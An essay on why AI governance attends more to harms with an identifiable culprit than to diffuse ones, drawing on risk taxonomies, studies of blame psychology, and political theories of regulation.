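# Why governance gravitates toward AI harms with an identifiable culprit

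## What makes a harm attributable or diffuse

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, public agencies and company commitments that aims to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Some of that harm has an identifiable culprit, such as a criminal who clones a voice to empty a bank account, or a firm that sells a faulty product. Other harm builds up from the ordinary, lawful conduct of many people and companies, as when many employers find they need fewer junior staff. Since at least 2019, critics have complained that AI policy concentrates on the first kind of harm and neglects the second.

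In one invented case, a fraud ring uses AI-generated voices to take $100 million from 1,000 people, or $100,000 each. In another, employers across a country adopt AI tools, hire fewer beginners and pay them slightly less, which costs a million people $100 each, also $100 million in total. The police would investigate the fraud, but it is much less clear whose job it would be even to notice the change in hiring.

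The cases differ on four questions that people often conflate: who caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, whether anyone can name the victims, and whether anyone can measure how much each contributor added. All four have clear answers for the fraud ring and none do for the hiring change, which makes them look like one question, but many cases have clear answers to only some of them. An anonymous scammer abroad intends the harm and the victim can be identified, yet the police may never learn who did it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists the difficulty of tracing fake content to its creators among the main problems for policymakers. A firm whose screening software wrongly rejects good applicants may intend no harm, and the applicants may never find out, but a regulator with access to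 the software could still trace the harm to the firm.

A harm is attributable if someone can trace it to a particular person, firm or state with evidence a court or regulator would accept. A diffuse harm comes from many contributors, whose conduct is often lawful and never decisive on its own. Neither definition depends on intent or the number of victims.

The fourth question, about shares, is the hardest. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which lawyers call the but-for test. If 5,000 employers contributed equally to the hiring change and their effects simply add up, each caused $20,000 of loss, or two cents per worker. Nobody would sue over that amount, and no statistician could distinguish it from the normal variation in wages. But the effects might not add up this way. Entry-level pay might instead drop once 3,000 employers have adopted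 the tools, because by then the going rate has moved. The rate would still move without any single employer, so under the but-for test none of the 5,000 caused any of the $100 million loss.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, cites the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted in a way that cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. When contributions interact like that, there may be no correct way to divide the total harm among them.

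Attributability comes in degrees, and better measurement can raise it, as the evidence on AI and jobs shows. Bengio and colleagues describe national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI use or exposure and overall employment. Studies that separated workers by age found that since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. A British study found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, above all for junior posts. None of this would satisfy a court that a given employer's software deprived a given graduate of a job, but the more detailed studies identify an affected group and a type of firm where the overall figures showed no effect.

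Harms can also become less attributable. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 framework of the conditions that defeat accountability for AI, includes responsibility shared across so many teams and levels of one organisation that no single actor is answerable. It also lists blame deflection, in which actors try to shift accountability onto others, and AI agents that spawn further agents, so that the chain of accountability is never fixed. A harm can therefore look diffuse because responsibility really is spread out, because nobody has collected the data, or because somebody wants it to look that way.

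### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 most people who worked on AI policy divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a deepfake in a phishing attack. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. People then tend to think of remedies that also act on the last step, such as punishing the offender, restricting the dangerous tool, or writing guidelines for engineers.

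Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the category of structural risk, which arises from incentives, competition and interaction among actors, not from one actor's malice or error. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. For AI, their examples include better surveillance of missile submarines, which could tempt a frightened state to strike early, and technology that favours large companies and so produces monopolies.

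To separate the perspectives, we can ask whether the risk would drop much if one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaved differently. If the risk would stay roughly the same, its causes are structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their test is close to the but-for test in law, but they treat a negative answer as a reason to look elsewhere for a remedy, while a court would dismiss the case.

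The blame for a harm can shift considerably as evidence comes in, as it did after a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The self-driving unit felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting it. Within about a year, the blame had moved from the machine to the engineers to their incentives, and each explanation was accurate but incomplete.

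The crash also shows that structural risk and diffuse harm are different. Market pressure helped cause it, but a court could still trace the death to one company. For this reason, Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, and that it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural. Later classifications have tended to treat structural risk as a separate category again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals other than those people intended) and systemic effects. Bengio and colleagues use misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warn that the categories overlap.

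In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to the terms themselves. Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI, the possibility that it destroys humanity, is structural, like climate change. To Krueger, "accident" suggests a surprise for which no one is to blame, but developers who cut corners under competitive pressure should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk to others for a large personal gain. Neither term covers the ordinary case of a foreseeable harm that someone chose to tolerate.

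Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the underlying distinction, whether the developers wanted the bad outcome, was perfectly natural even if the terms were poor. Rohin Shah argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as though no person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

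This is partly a disagreement about a word's connotations, but Shah's reply also implies that describing a harm as structural can obscure who is responsible for it. A comment under Whittlestone's post sets out the finer scale used in criminal law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, negligence about a chance one should have known, and finally accident. The fraud ring belongs at the top of this scale and the Uber engineers, on the facts above, somewhere in the middle. The 5,000 employers have no obvious place on it, since each may know what the trend is doing to young workers and also know that stopping alone would change nothing.

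### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha sorts harms by who suffers them, rather than by cause as the categories of accident, misuse and structure do. She defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and uses biased facial recognition as a running example. A person whom the police wrongly stop because of it suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to people of colour who are subject to the system. Societal harm is damage to the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everyone holds, including people the cameras never record. Her other examples of societal harm are the manipulation of voters, which damages democracy, and opaque software in public offices, which weakens the rule of law.

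European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful AI practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often will not. AI systems are opaque, so people do not know about the harm or cannot prove what caused it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a complaint (the threshold problem). And people may consent to a practice because they gain from it, even though others bear some of the consequences (the egocentrism problem). The hiring change closely fits the first two. An applicant who hears nothing back does not know why, and a $100 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The fraud victims, by contrast, know they have lost $100,000.

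Societal harm is also hard to attribute because it tends to appear late, when the link to its cause is harder to trace. It usually comes from repetition, so no single use of a system does the damage and no single user feels responsible. Smuha finds many contributors at three levels: the components inside a system, the people inside the organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that use similar systems. At the last level, she considers it virtually impossible to identify the cause, if there is a single one. Human rights law helps only in part, because it typically requires a person who can show an injury. Smuha thinks public monitoring, like that done by environmental agencies, can narrow the knowledge gap, so attributability depends partly on what governments choose to measure.

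Smuha's categories do not correspond to the distinction between attributable and diffuse harms. One company's voter-manipulation campaign would be a societal harm with a known culprit. The hiring change, as described, is a collective harm made up of a million small losses, with no culprit. It would also be a societal harm if it closed off the usual route into skilled work, because everyone has some stake in that route. Because Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback, the hiring change may not count as harm at all if each employer acted lawfully and reasonably. That may be the right legal answer, but a plain loss of welfare is a better starting point for asking what governments should attend to, since requiring wrongfulness could exclude such cases before they are considered.

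### Three meanings of systemic risk

Much of the policy debate about diffuse harm uses the term "systemic risk", which has three meanings that barely overlap.

The oldest definition of systemic risk considered here comes from finance. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote it for the G20 governments after the crisis that began in 2007. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that stems from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy. The definition rests on the idea of negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Each bank manages its own risks but has little reason to manage their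 effects on everyone else. Small institutions can be "collectively significant" if they get into trouble at the same time. Because the definition requires a disruption to financial services, a collapse in asset prices that only makes people poorer is not systemic.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk specific to the most advanced, or "high-impact", capabilities that general-purpose AI can have. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The definition includes effects on society, but the legal duty applies to one model and the company that provides it. The voluntary code that explains how to comply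 names four risks that every such provider must assess. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Providers are also expected to look for other risks.

AI safety reports tend to use "systemic risk" in nearly the opposite sense from the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and they note that this conflicts with EU law. Their two main examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is thus a systemic risk under the AI Act but a misuse risk in the safety report. The hiring change is a systemic risk in the report and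 a doubtful case under the AI Act, and it would count as systemic in finance only if banks started to fail.

The scope of the European wording is open to interpretation. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the AI Act's definition, reviewed 86 academic papers and identified 13 categories of risk, including economic disruption and the concentration of power. They concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate. That describes diffuse harm quite well, and it is an awkward fit for a rule that applies to one provider at a time.

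### The culprit-bias claim

Three kinds of culprit recur in AI policy: the foreign adversary, the malicious user and the single firm. They correspond roughly to three of Critch and Russell's six types of risk, which involve states that use AI as a weapon, criminals who do so, and companies that knowingly let their products do damage in pursuit of profit or influence. Another of their types covers harm from a scattered set of creators, none of whom is uniquely accountable. Researchers' descriptions of risk follow a related pattern. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that codes the cause the literature gives for each risk, 81% of entries on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are attributed to human decisions or actions. But most entries on socioeconomic harm are also attributed mainly to humans, a category too broad to identify who is responsible.

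**Culprit bias is the tendency of governance to give attributable harms more attention than their severity and tractability justify.** Severity covers both how bad a harm is and how likely it is. Tractability is how much harm an additional unit of effort would prevent. Governments could therefore pay more attention to attributable harms than to diffuse ones without being biased. Attention means laws, enforcement, money and staff, so counting how often policy documents mention each risk is only a start. If attributable and diffuse harms of equal severity and tractability get equal attention, the claim that governance has a culprit bias is false.

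The two opening cases involve the same total loss in dollars but differ in severity. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level. If everyone involved starts with $200,000, the fraud reduces welfare by 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 units, and the hiring change reduces it by about 500, which makes the fraud 1.4 times as bad. If everyone starts with $110,000, the fraud nearly wipes out its victims' wealth and is about 2.6 times as bad. It would therefore be reasonable for a government to work somewhat harder on the fraud. If it worked a hundred times harder, severity measured this way would not explain the difference in effort, and the government would have to justify it by tractability. Severity could justify a far larger difference for AI risks such as engineered pathogens, where there may be a culprit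 and also a small chance of an enormous number of deaths.

Tractability is harder to allow for, because it depends partly on having a culprit to stop, fine or deter. If tractability is measured only by how well punishment works, diffuse harms will always look hopeless and the claim will fail by definition. A fair comparison uses the best available tool for each harm, including tools that need no culprit, such as a tax or a limit on total pollution. Someone can also be responsible for preventing a harm that has no culprit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, regardless of who was most vulnerable.

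In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, observe that the public and regulators focused on the illegal sharing of data and left the wider use of AI for political targeting alone. A bias toward harms with an identifiable culprit would produce this response, but the case can mislead, because sensible regulators would also be expected to focus on a clear breach of the law when they had no agreed remedy for the rest.

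There are three competing explanations for such cases. The first is culprit bias, meaning that people look for someone to blame, as experiments suggest, and governments follow them further than the size of the harm warrants. The second is that the preference is mostly justified, because rules work best where somebody can be made to obey them or pay for the damage. The third, which echoes Shah's worry about the word "structural", is that governance identifies too few culprits, since many harms that seem diffuse come from decisions by a small number of powerful firms and governments.

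## The case that blame steers regulation

Stated as an argument, the culprit-bias view has four premises:

1. Some diffuse harms from AI may be as grave as the attributable ones.
2. Governments put less effort into the diffuse harms.
3. Differences in tractability do not explain the whole gap in effort.
4. People's readiness to blame explains much of the rest.

Someone could accept premises 1 to 3 but reject premise 4, because company lobbying or the slow pace of most diffuse harms might produce the same gap. Psychologists have also come closer to testing premise 4 than the others.

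### How grave diffuse AI harms could be

The hiring change in the invented case costs $100 million, which is tiny for a national economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that changes like this could lead humanity to permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system seizes power and no developer intends it.

Kulveit and colleagues start from why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the systems also need people's work. Firms pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most work more cheaply, that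 income would stop flowing to workers, who would lose their influence as consumers and their power to strike. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to keep its citizens represented.

None of the participants has to want this outcome. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. The argument also includes a step much like the hiring change. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers and students stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely. In the milder version, people stay wealthy through shares or state payments but lose their say over what the economy produces, and strong growth hides the loss. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

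The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that all the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the problem worse. A society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that companies which gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, so that each defence weakens as people come to need it. That reply is most convincing late in the process. Early on, workers still have votes, wages and the ability to strike, and a backlash at that point could change the outcome. The objection is therefore a reason to think disempowerment less likely, but no less grave if it happens. Jedlička does not expect a smooth transition either, since the mere expectation of very advanced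 AI could set off major social conflict, which would be another grave harm with no single culprit.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on the subject assumes a "decisive" path, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends or cripples civilisation.

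Jedlička makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh, and it matters even more here because small harms accumulate only if societies are slow to repair them. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to a country's institutions every year, and the country repairs a fixed share of the existing damage annually. If it repairs half, the damage levels off at 10 / 0.5 = 20 units. If it repairs a tenth, the damage climbs towards 10 / 0.1 = 100 units. If institutions become dangerously fragile at 50 units, the country reaches that point only at the slower repair rate, in the seventh year. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if AI also damages the capacity for repair. Kasirzadeh does argue that the disruptions would reinforce one another, but leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work.

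Many of the harms on Kasirzadeh's path would also have a culprit. By Jedlička's summary, the path includes manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Prosecuting hackers would therefore slow the accumulation of harm too, but the total has no culprit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and driven by many agents, with no single defining event. It suggests that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

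This supports premise 1 as worded, with the qualifier "may". It does not show that diffuse harms deserve equal effort, because showing that would require some idea of how likely each outcome is.

### Whether there is a gap to explain

Testing Premise 2 requires counts of laws, budgets and policy documents. Kulveit and colleagues offer only the general observation that misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, in both governance and technical research.

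Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, which weakens premise 3. A sceptic can reply that governments are right to put their effort elsewhere. But the plan could be missing because few people develop remedies for a problem that nobody funds. On a neglected problem, more effort can also go to easier work, such as estimating how far disempowerment has already gone, which they suggest and which requires no plan for stopping it. These points make premise 3 plausible, but nobody has measured the tractability of both kinds of harm on the same scale.

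### Intention makes the same damage look larger

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people misjudge the size of a harm when someone meant to cause it. In one experiment, 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost the employees part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that the executive made it deliberately so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that people who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

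A rating on a scale might express disapproval more than a belief about damage, so a later experiment asked for estimates in dollars. Fifty-five people read about a town with a water shortage, then saw a rapid series of losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. Those who thought a man had diverted the river by accident guessed $2,753 on average. Those who thought he had done it deliberately guessed $5,120, which is 79% too high. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the error persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate. It also persisted when people could enter punitive damages separately, so they were not simply adding a fine to their estimates.

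Scientific American describes the comparison as an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science describes it as a drought. A drought is closer to a diffuse harm because it has no culprit, whereas an accidental diversion still has a careless one.

It can be sensible to respond more strongly to deliberate harm because the wrongdoer may do it again. That could justify spending more on prevention, but not adding up past losses incorrectly. Ames and Fiske attribute the error to a motivation to blame, which fully accounted for the effect statistically in their data. They then measured this motivation more directly in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), using methods borrowed from research on animals. People who had read about a deliberate harm chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing tasks more often than people who had read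 about an unintended one. Another experiment measured how much effort people put into blaming and how long they kept at it. Ames and Fiske interpret the results as evidence that intent motivates people to blame, beyond showing them that the actor deserves it.

Studies in other settings have also found that intent affects how people judge harm. In an experiment reported in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, average ratings of harm were 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the person had good intentions. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants wanted to punish deliberate harm to an object more than accidental harm to a person. The average punishment scores were 37.1 and 21.4, compared with 54.5 for deliberate harm to a person. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on blame, reports that deliberate violations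 attract more blame than unintended ones across cultures, even when the unintended ones do severe damage.

Most diffuse harm from AI is a by-product of something else, such as cutting costs, and people also judge harm more leniently when it is a by-product. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated a 2002 experiment in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Both groups judged actions that caused harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that caused it directly. The difference was about 0.46 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.70 found in the original experiment.

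None of these participants judged harm for a living, so *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 people who had no legal training. The judges averaged 19 years in criminal law and the attorneys 13. Everyone read short stories in which one person harmed another. The harm was deliberate in half the stories and accidental in the other half, with an equivalent range of injuries in each half. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how severe the harm was.

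All three groups rated deliberate harms as more severe than accidental ones. Judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms as severely as the untrained group did, but they rated accidental harms as less severe and wanted less punishment for them. The gap between deliberate and accidental harm was therefore wider among the experts. Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise weakens some biases, and gruesome descriptions swayed only the untrained group's moral judgments. But if the gap in severity ratings is what draws effort away from unintended harms, legal training does not help. A severity rating has no correct answer, though, unlike the bill for a water shortage, and some of the experts' gap may reflect professional habit, since criminal law routinely requires them to distinguish intent from accident.

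### A known offender makes less difference

Culprit bias is supposed to cover careless firms as well as malicious people. This would require people to react to simply knowing who caused a harm, even an unintended one, and the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they react to intention.

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more than an unidentified one, even when the identification reveals nothing meaningful about the person. Participants played a game in which they could keep their money or put it into a shared pot that benefited everyone. Those who had contributed could then pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had not. The anger they reported accounted for the harsher punishment of identified players.

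Later experiments often found the opposite. Blanke and Twardawski review these experiments in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Two of them come from studies that Tehila Kogut published in 2011. In one, Kogut asked people to take the side of either the victim or the offender. Those on the victim's side wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those on the offender's side wanted to punish an identified offender less. In the other, people took no side and were also more lenient towards identified offenders.

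Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, ran three experiments in which a total of 3,988 Israelis read conflicting accounts of an alleged case of sexual harassment. Giving the accused a first name made readers see them as more credible, more moral and less to blame. Fewer readers thought harassment had taken place, and support for acting against the accused fell. Because the facts were in dispute, the name may have worked by making a denial more believable, which would not happen with an offender whose guilt is clear.

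Blanke and Twardawski think the results are mixed because victims punish an identified offender more harshly, while uninvolved third parties are more lenient. To test this, they designed an online experiment about a pickpocket and submitted the plan for review before collecting any data. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan in principle in September 2024. The results appear to be unpublished. The related and more famous claim that people give more to an identified victim than to an anonymous one is also in doubt. Blanke and Twardawski cite several failed replications and a 2024 reanalysis that found strong evidence that the average effect is absent. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who reviewed their plan and had led some of the failed replications, wrote that the evidence had changed his views on the whole field.

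If Blanke and Twardawski are right, identifiability could work against culprit bias, because legislators, regulators and most voters are third parties to any given harm. But all of these experiments compare an identifiable offender with an unidentifiable one. None compares an offender with no offender, which is the comparison that matters for the hiring change, so they provide little evidence about culprit bias in either direction. The drought version of the Ames and Fiske experiment comes closer to that comparison.

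### How blame could reach a legislature

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argues that a bad situation becomes a political problem only when people see it as something humans cause and can change. Rival groups therefore compete to explain who or what is responsible. Stone sorts their explanations by whether the action was purposeful and whether anyone intended the consequences. In an accidental story, neither is true. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes and floods as examples. In an intentional story, both are true, as when companies chose profit over controlling their pollution. In an inadvertent story, a deliberate act has side effects that were unforeseen or due to carelessness. In a mechanical story, someone carries out their intentions through an intermediary with no will of its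 own, such as a machine that runs as designed.

All four stories could be told about the hiring change. Employers can describe it as progress that nobody controls. An economist might call it a side effect of cutting costs. A union could say that bosses chose to replace young people, or that they hid the choice inside software. Stone thought that complex explanations with many contributors do badly in politics because they offer nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. Stone's theory thus predicts that a diffuse AI harm will get attention when someone manages to retell it as deliberate.

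Lobbying would produce much the same pattern of weak rules where nobody is blamed, since companies will pay to spread the story that nobody is at fault. The two explanations predict different outcomes when the story changes but the companies' interests do not, for example after a leak of internal documents. If strict rules follow, the new story had an effect that lobbying alone would not have had.

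James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), looked instead at who bears the burden of a policy and who benefits from it. Combining the two gives four kinds of politics, shown here with AI examples.

| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: AI developers must pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: a handful of AI developers must pass safety tests |
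| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidise data centres | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund retraining for all workers |

A levy on the 5,000 employers in the invented case would belong to entrepreneurial politics. If it recovered the whole loss, each employer would pay $20,000, enough to justify joining a campaign against it, while each worker would gain $100, too little to justify joining a campaign for it. Wilson thought that such policies pass only when somebody rouses the public, often by exposing a scandal, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. Since a scandal usually needs someone to blame, the lobbyists win by default when a harm has no culprit. On this account, blame is how a scattered public overcomes organised opposition, so blame and lobbying are not really rival explanations.

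Wilson's grid also explains why action against foreign companies is so easy. If a government bans a foreign AI product, much of the cost falls on a firm with no local voters, while local competitors gain. Either lobbying or blame could explain such a ban. Export controls on advanced AI chips are a better test because they cost domestic chipmakers sales. The United States still introduced such controls against China in 2022, and the chipmakers' lobbying does not easily explain that decision. Blaming an adversary would explain it, but so would a sober estimate of the military risk.

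R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass them to somebody else or find a scapegoat. A minister would dread explaining why nobody had stopped an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. A slow fall in entry-level pay would worry the minister much less, because voters cannot connect it to anything the minister did, and they still couldn't if the matter were left to a voluntary code.

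An explanation based on lobbying predicts the same inaction at this stage. But voters also punish governments for recessions, which have no single culprit. Weaver's theory therefore predicts that politicians will act on job losses once the losses are large and visible, even if no employer has done anything wrong and employers still object. On this view, politicians neglect a diffuse harm because people do not notice it, and the lack of a culprit matters only to the extent that it makes the harm harder to notice.

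Blaming a scapegoat can also do damage. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) study of how American politicians use threats to win support compares China with climate change and looks back at earlier threats. George W. Bush's administration won support from both parties for the Iraq War. The emphasis on a global communist threat after the Second World War fuelled the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy and ruined the lives of people across the country. A political system that depends on having a culprit may therefore blame the wrong one, as well as overlook harms that have none.

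### Sudden events and slow ones

Policy researchers call an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A hurricane has no culprit but can still change building codes, so focusing events could explain the gap in effort without relying on blame.

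American reactions to terrorism and climate change show how hard it is to separate blame from other explanations. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, noted that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. This comparison does not establish which policy would have prevented more harm. Sunstein's explanation is that people estimate costs and benefits intuitively, and that several habits of mind distort the estimate: the availability heuristic (judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind), neglect of probability, outrage and short-sightedness. Of these, only outrage requires someone to blame. Sunstein expected Americans to support expensive climate policy only if the costs seemed low or if new information, perhaps a salient incident,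 persuaded them that they had much to gain soon.

Some AI harms could help show whether suddenness or blame attracts regulation. The flash crash of 2010 was sudden but arose from the interaction of many firms' algorithms. Screening software that quietly rejects good applicants for years has an identifiable vendor but no sudden event. If suddenness attracts regulation, events like the flash crash should get more regulatory effort than the software, relative to the harm they do. If blame attracts it, the software should get more once investigators have identified the vendor. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid couldn't separate the two explanations, because it would be sudden and have a culprit. The lobbying explanation also predicts that companies will regain their influence as public attention fades, and that hastily passed rules will weaken.

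### From the laboratory to the legislature

Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers may devote too much to murder and terrorism and too little to problems such as malnutrition and global warming. They base this conjecture about governments on people who read a short story and estimated a sum, and it could be wrong in several ways.

The effect may be too small to explain large gaps in effort. If voters overestimated deliberate harm by 79%, the $100 million fraud would look like $179 million. For people who start with $200,000, the fraud was already about 1.4 times as bad as the hiring change, so it would now seem about 2.5 times as bad. If a government worked a hundred times harder on the fraud than on the hiring change, a factor of 40 would remain unexplained. Anger may add to the effect, because people want to punish as well as prevent, but no experiment described here measures how anger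 changes budgets or staff. Misjudged damage can explain moderate gaps, but larger ones would also require political causes or real differences in tractability.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, legislators also have to divide a fixed budget between harms with a culprit and harms without one, at least in principle. Seeing both kinds of harm side by side might correct the error, though the study by Baez and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Its participants rated deliberate and accidental harms in the same session and still judged the deliberate ones more severe. Institutions may correct the error more reliably than individuals can. An agency that has to publish an estimate of costs and benefits must include the $2,862 regardless of who diverted the river. Culprit bias should then be weaker in such agencies than in legislatures, which can respond directly to public anger.

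None of these studies included legislators, but legislators who want to be re-elected may act on their voters' bias without sharing it. On the evidence, voters react strongly to bad intentions, but their reaction to identified offenders is uncertain. Foreign adversaries and malicious users should therefore attract the most policy effort for a given amount of harm. A careless firm should attract much less, perhaps hardly more than a harm with no culprit. If laws concentrate on careless firms instead, intention cannot be the main reason.

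Governments also spend heavily on harms that nobody caused. Rich countries devote far more of their budgets to pensions, health care and support for people out of work than to police and courts. Blame cannot be steering all of government, or these programmes would be small. It may influence regulation more than spending. Regulation restricts what particular people may do, which raises the question of what they did wrong, whereas spending requires only a group of people who deserve help. If so, a government would be more likely to respond to the hiring change by paying for retraining than by limiting how employers use AI, even if limits would prevent more of the harm.

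## The case for regulating where someone can be held responsible

Even if voters exaggerate deliberate harm, governments may be right to concentrate on harms with an identifiable culprit. Defenders of that priority make four main arguments. First, nobody should bear a legal burden without proof that they did harm. Second, duties work best when they fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Third, the gravest risks from AI depend on what a few companies do. Fourth, diffuse harms are already covered by laws, most of them older than modern AI. If these arguments hold, governments would favour attributable harms even if no voter got angry. Premise 3 of the culprit-bias argument, that tractability does not explain the whole gap in effort, would then be false.

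### Proof before burdens

A court that awards damages takes money from one person and gives it to another, and judges normally require proof that the first person caused the second one's loss. Under the but-for test, a claim fails if the same loss would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Courts usually make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned without it, but both fire-setters are held liable. That exception only covers people who acted wrongfully, so it does little for the workers in the hypothetical hiring change, where the 5,000 employers broke no duty.

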